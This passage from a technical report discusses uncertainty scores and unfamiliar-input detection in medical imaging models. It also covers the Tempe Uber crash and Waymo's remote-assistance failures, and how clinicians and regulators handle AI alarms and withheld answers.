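The sum of these values over all classes approximately equals the mutual information. Suppose half the predictions give severe disease a probability of 2% and the other half 10%. The average is 6% and the variance is 0.0016, so the contribution is 0.0016 / 0.12 = 0.013. If half the predictions give a healthy eye a probability of 82% and the other half 90%, the variance is also 0.0016, but the contribution is only 0.0009. The same disagreement of eight percentage points contributes about 14 times as much for the rarer grade. Without the division by μₖ, a class with a low average probability could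 never contribute much, because its variance is always small.

The experiment used 39,970 retinal photographs with four grades, the upper two of which require treatment. The system withheld the 20% of answers with the highest score. The researchers then counted how many of the remaining patients who needed treatment had received a grade that did not call for it:

| Score used to withhold answers | Patients needing treatment who were missed |
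|---|---|
| Total entropy | 40.1% |
| Mutual information | 33.9% |
| Larger Cₖ of the two serious grades | 30.2% |

The new score helped, but it still missed three in ten of these patients, which is too many for a screening programme. Its advantage over mutual information was larger when averaged over all withholding rates, with a 35% lower miss rate. That gain nearly disappeared when Monte Carlo dropout replaced the Bayesian network. With dropout, a related score worked much better, cutting the average miss rate by 54% compared with mutual information. This score rises when the predictions move probability back and forth between a serious grade and a mild one.

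The values for each class can also distinguish kinds of error. Mutual information was 0.024 when the model graded the most serious disease as healthy and 0.027 when it chose the next most serious grade, a much less dangerous mistake, so a threshold on mutual information would not separate them. However, the contributions from each class differed. In the dangerous errors, most of the uncertainty fell on the second most serious grade, while in the milder errors there was more uncertainty about the healthy grade. A doctor would need training to read such a pattern because it is not obvious.

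Focusing on the serious classes is less useful for finding unfamiliar patients. On the newborns' records mentioned earlier, the contribution of the class "dies" had an AUROC of 0.74, versus 0.82 for the sum over both classes. Nobody knows in advance which class's contribution an unfamiliar patient will affect, so a hospital needs both scores to catch dangerous errors and new kinds of patient.

### Models with unknown training data

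Large pretrained models make it harder to define "unfamiliar" because they are trained on so many images. UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP are medical versions of CLIP, the image-and-text model used on road scenes above. BioMedCLIP was trained on fifteen million image-text pairs. A hospital can use such a model without further training by describing the known classes in words. If no description fits an image well, the image may be unfamiliar.

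In *CLASP*, Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) tested both models on chest X-rays, with normal lungs and pneumonia in adults as the familiar classes. Their detector compares each image with every description at several layers, adds visual features and computes one Mahalanobis distance from the familiar images. The table gives the detector's AUROC in percent. The ranges come from tests with two and with eight descriptions.

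| Unfamiliar images | UniMedCLIP | BioMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Other findings on chest X-rays | 65–66 | 57 |
| Chest X-rays of children | 99.9 | 96–97 |
| Everyday photographs | 100 | 100 |

The detector did worst on X-rays with findings outside the known labels, missing most of them. Refusal matters most for these X-rays because every known label would be wrong, whereas a child's X-ray can still show pneumonia, so a known label may be right. A threshold that catches 95% of these unfamiliar findings would also reject at least 85% of the familiar X-rays.

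Simpler detectors depended heavily on the wording. A detector that used only UniMedCLIP's confidence in the best description had an AUROC of 47% on the children's X-rays with two descriptions and 78% on the same images with eight. The choice of model can matter just as much. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai et al., 2026) lists one earlier detector that separated near anomalies from familiar brain scans perfectly with UniMedCLIP but had an AUROC of 50% with BioMedCLIP.

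The test images may also have been in the model's training data. A model trained on thousands of stroke scans is familiar with strokes, even if the hospital's list of classes leaves them out. Anthony and colleagues excluded such pretrained models from their study because the training data probably included the public test sets or similar images.

One way to check whether images are unfamiliar to a model is to test whether it can already classify them. *ReMaD* (2026) reports that several general pretrained models classified the MIDOG tissue crops with only 22% to 32% accuracy, and takes this as a sign that the crops fall outside what the models have learned. With three classes, that accuracy is no better than guessing. But low accuracy is weak evidence that the images are new, because a model may have been trained on many similar tissue slides without learning to label them if their captions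 did not mention dividing cells.

A hospital can avoid part of this problem by defining "familiar" images as those on which it has checked the model, instead of those in the training data. Islam and colleagues do this in effect by fitting their detector to a separate set of familiar images. An alarm then means that an image differs from those the hospital has checked. The model might still read that image correctly, but the hospital has no evidence that it will.

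## What the system does after it reports uncertainty

An alarm helps only if the response to it is safer than acting on the model's answer. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, a test car's software labelled a pedestrian as an unknown object several times in the last few seconds before impact. Each time, it predicted that she would stay where she was.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber used to test automated driving approached at about 44 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The table is based on the car's own data, as given in the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

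| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted motion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
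| 1.5 | Other (unknown) | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. To predict an object's path, the software used the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle's goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

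Each change of label also discarded the object's earlier positions, and a program needs at least two positions to work out a speed. Suppose a person is 1 metre from the kerb at first, 2.4 metres from it after one second and 3.8 metres after two. The person is walking at 1.4 metres per second and, at that pace, will be 6.6 metres from the kerb after two more seconds. If the label changes at every measurement, the program has only the latest position and can't calculate the speed.

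The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but no sound warned her to. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. In that case, the software was designed to slow the car gradually and sound an alert instead of braking fully. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

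At the software's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 44 mph. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the Volvo was still 74 metres away. By the time the software detected the emergency, only about 22 metres remained. Braking immediately at that point could not have prevented the crash, but it would have cut the impact speed to roughly 23 mph if the brakes had built up force as quickly as Uber later allowed.

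The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The software's errors were not the official cause, but the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's known limits. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking during automated driving and, a few months before the crash, had reduced the crew from two people to one.

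After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, so the car brakes hard even if it can only soften a collision. Uber also left Volvo's braking system on, restored the second crew member and limited tests to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence about other unknown objects, since the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing the delay, but only at speeds up to 25 mph.

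### What an unknown object might do

A car has to predict how an object will move even when its software can't identify the object. Assuming that the object will continue at its measured speed, which doesn't depend on the label, is a better default than assuming that it will stand still, which works for a fallen branch but not for a person. To use measured speed in Tempe, the software would have had to keep the measurements it already had.

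The most cautious assumption is that any unknown object might run into the road. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared takes 2.8 seconds to stop from 44 mph, and a person running at 3 metres per second covers 8.4 metres in that time. The car would have to slow down for every unknown object within about 8 metres of its lane. Many of these would be parking meters and utility boxes, which detectors often flag, so the car would drive very slowly through most city streets.

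A reasonable compromise is to plan for more than one possibility. If an object's label switches between "vehicle" and "other", the car can prepare for both predicted paths instead of relying on only the latest one. The switching is also a sign of uncertainty, and in Tempe it began 3.8 seconds before impact. If the car had braked gently from then on, at 2 metres per second squared, it would have been about 10 metres short of the woman at the moment it actually hit her, and travelling at about 28 mph. Hard braking could then have stopped it in roughly that distance. A gentle slowdown does little harm if the alarm is false, so it can have a much lower threshold than an emergency stop.

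### Responses in a car and in a clinic

| Response | Setting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Car | Sharp braking can cause a collision from behind |
| Keep tracking without a label | Car | Sudden changes of direction are hard to predict |
| Stop in a safe place | Car | There may be no safe place nearby |
| Ask a remote assistant | Car | The assistant may be slow, busy or wrong |
| Repeat the measurement | Clinic | Does not help with an unlisted disease |
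| Refer to a clinician | Clinic | Takes up staff time, and the case may be hard for people too |
| Withhold the answer | Clinic | Staff may misinterpret the missing answer |

A pause usually does less harm in a clinic than on the road. A nurse can repeat an ECG within minutes, and most patients are no worse off for the wait. COMPOSER, the sepsis model described earlier, can withhold a prediction and try again an hour later. Delay does harm in some cases, such as a suspected stroke. A car at 100 km/h, however, travels 28 metres every second, and even a stationary car can block an ambulance.

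Remote assistance can help a car that has stopped at a confusing junction, but it is too slow for sudden hazards, such as an armchair on a highway. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's assistants answer requests from a robotaxi's software, which can reject their advice, and do not drive the car. The median delay in each direction is 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 100 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during the half-second round trip to an assistant abroad, and the assistant also needs time to read the request and answer it.

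If a car can't reach an assistant in time, it needs another fallback. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies in 2026 and reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that several of them design their cars to enter a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off the road. The office points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without the help it requested.

People can also give the wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped on January 12, 2026, for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a request to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The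 findings are preliminary.

The car would have been safer if it had waited. All seven companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car did not ignore it. A safer design could require stronger evidence to start moving than to stay still. For example, the car could ask a second assistant whenever an answer contradicts what the cameras seem to show.

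### Whether clinicians decide better

Some doctors would welcome a model that can withhold its answer. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complained in an interview for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. Researchers often estimate the benefit of withholding answers by assuming that clinicians then decide as they would have without AI.

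To test that assumption, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians an online survey about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease, and each condition had its own treatment. The study had three steps:

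1. Each clinician treated three patients without AI.
2. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to two groups. One group would see every AI prediction. In the other, a message that the model "defers to you" would replace predictions likely to mislead.
3. Each clinician treated six more patients, three of whom had at least one such prediction.

The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was likely to mislead.

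| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Misleading prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "Defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues note that missed treatment may be the more harmful mistake for these patients. Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions whose predictions they could still see.

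Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the share of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher with the message than without AI, compared with 13 points among those who had not. Experience with these tools may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

The study tests how people respond to a withheld answer, not how well an uncertainty score works. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and included a few correct ones to make the selection imperfect. A real score would miss some wrong predictions and probably withhold more correct ones. The patients assessed without AI also always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison.

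Referral is also limited because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026) tested a model that scores lung cancer slides for a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. Pathologists disagreed more on the slides that the model referred as uncertain. It makes sense to check these slides, but one pathologist's answer may not be enough to determine the score.

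*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) gives figures for a similar pattern in diseases of the voice box. Before they saw the model's output, clinicians were right in 55.2% of the assessments where the model was also right, but in only 38.6% of those where it was wrong. After they saw the output, these figures changed to 70.0% and 29.9%. The model was right in 67% of the assessments, so the overall accuracy was

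without the model: 0.67 × 55.2 + 0.33 × 38.6 ≈ 49.7%
with the model: 0.67 × 70.0 + 0.33 × 29.9 ≈ 56.8%
with every wrong output withheld: 0.67 × 70.0 + 0.33 × 38.6 ≈ 59.6%

Even a perfect detector of wrong answers would have raised accuracy with the model by less than three points. That estimate also assumes that clinicians are not influenced by a missing answer, an assumption that failed in the respiratory study.

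A system can show its uncertainty next to an answer instead of withholding the answer. In a randomised trial, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists checked whether mock prescriptions contained the right medicine. Those whose AI showed its uncertainty were more likely to reject a correctly filled prescription, even when the AI recommended accepting it. Those whose AI gave only an answer sometimes relied on the AI too much.

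How the system reports uncertainty may also matter. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) found that uncertainty about chest X-rays helped AI agents when it was given as a yes-or-no flag, but not as raw numbers. Doctors may respond differently than AI agents do.

Asking doctors to judge for themselves when to trust a model is also not enough. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians who had to make this judgement got 41.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 46% for ten who did not have to. The groups were too small to show a real difference. But the first group judged correctly whether to trust the AI only 61.5% of the time, so their judgement was a poor substitute for a good uncertainty score.

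### Too many alarms or too few

Staff may start to ignore alarms after many false ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Rudner and Toner add that interface design and user training can greatly affect how useful uncertainty estimates are.

In German breast cancer screening, radiologists do use an alarm that appears rarely. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this "safety net", which alerts radiologists to images the AI rates as highly suspicious. In 260,739 examinations by radiologists who used the AI, the alert appeared 2,233 times, or about once in 117 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those led to a cancer diagnosis. They accepted nearly half of the alerts even though only about one in eleven found a cancer. The alert flags likely cancers rather than unfamiliar images, so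 this example shows only that people can tolerate a high proportion of false alarms when alarms are rare.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a related design. The AI set aside the examinations it was confident were normal and sent the rest to a radiologist without showing its classification. These included both suspicious and uncertain examinations, so a radiologist could not take a missing label as a sign that an image was harmless. This might avoid the problem with the "defers to you" message. But the simulation used decisions that radiologists had made earlier without AI, so it could not test whether this sorting would change how they read the images.

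Alarms can also be too rare to keep people attentive. The Tempe operator was supposed to keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, but for long periods she did not have to intervene. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber later installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds, which is a more realistic safeguard than expecting a person to watch for a rare failure without help.

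### Many requests at once

A referral system has to handle peak demand as well as average demand. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

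In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. There were no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as traffic jams. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

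City officials described more serious effects. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Both SFCTA and KQED report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they seem to have counted stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

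Staffing based on normal demand fails during a power cut because the requests have a common cause. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. If each car independently had a 1% chance of needing help in any minute, the assistants would receive about 30 requests a minute and almost never more than 50. A power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain at the same time, so their requests are no longer independent.

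Even a small excess soon causes long waits. Suppose the 70 assistants can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 140. If demand rises to 170 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 requests every minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant.

Stopped cars also make the problem worse. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

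Waymo's main changes let staff handle a surge of requests as one event. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now alerts staff, who can mark a whole area as without power. Cars in that area then send fewer requests. This reduces the backlog but also removes a human check from many junctions, so the company has to be sure its cars can handle dark lights without help.

A hospital can face the same problem when it replaces a scanner. If the detector flags every image from the new machine, the radiologists may receive hundreds of referrals in a day. They could keep patients safe for a while by reading each image, but it is better to stop using the model on that scanner, tell the radiologists why, and test whether the model still works on its images. The hospital also needs enough radiologists to read the scans in the meantime, which may be difficult if it has reduced its staff because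 of the model.

### What the rules require

Anthony and colleagues note that recent US and EU guidance stresses that machine-learning systems need to handle unfamiliar inputs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also authorises each medical device for a stated intended use, so a program cleared to find lung tumours is not cleared for abdominal scans. But a statement of intended use can't stop a misrouted scan from reaching the program, so the hospital still needs a technical check to catch it.

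The EU AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The respiratory study suggests that this awareness may not be enough, because its clinicians had confirmed in writing what a withheld answer meant and still missed more treatments.

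For cars, the international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate. The Tempe crash is an example, since the car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that the federal road safety regulator require companies to submit a safety assessment, which was then voluntary, before testing automated cars on public roads.

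Few rules deal specifically with remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for assistants' qualifications, response times or location. KQED reports that a 2024 California law gave companies until July 1, 2026, to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. The state's utilities regulator defines a reportable "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help.

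No company would tell the Senate office how often its cars send requests for help. Without that figure, a city can't estimate how many assistants a fleet would need during the next power cut.
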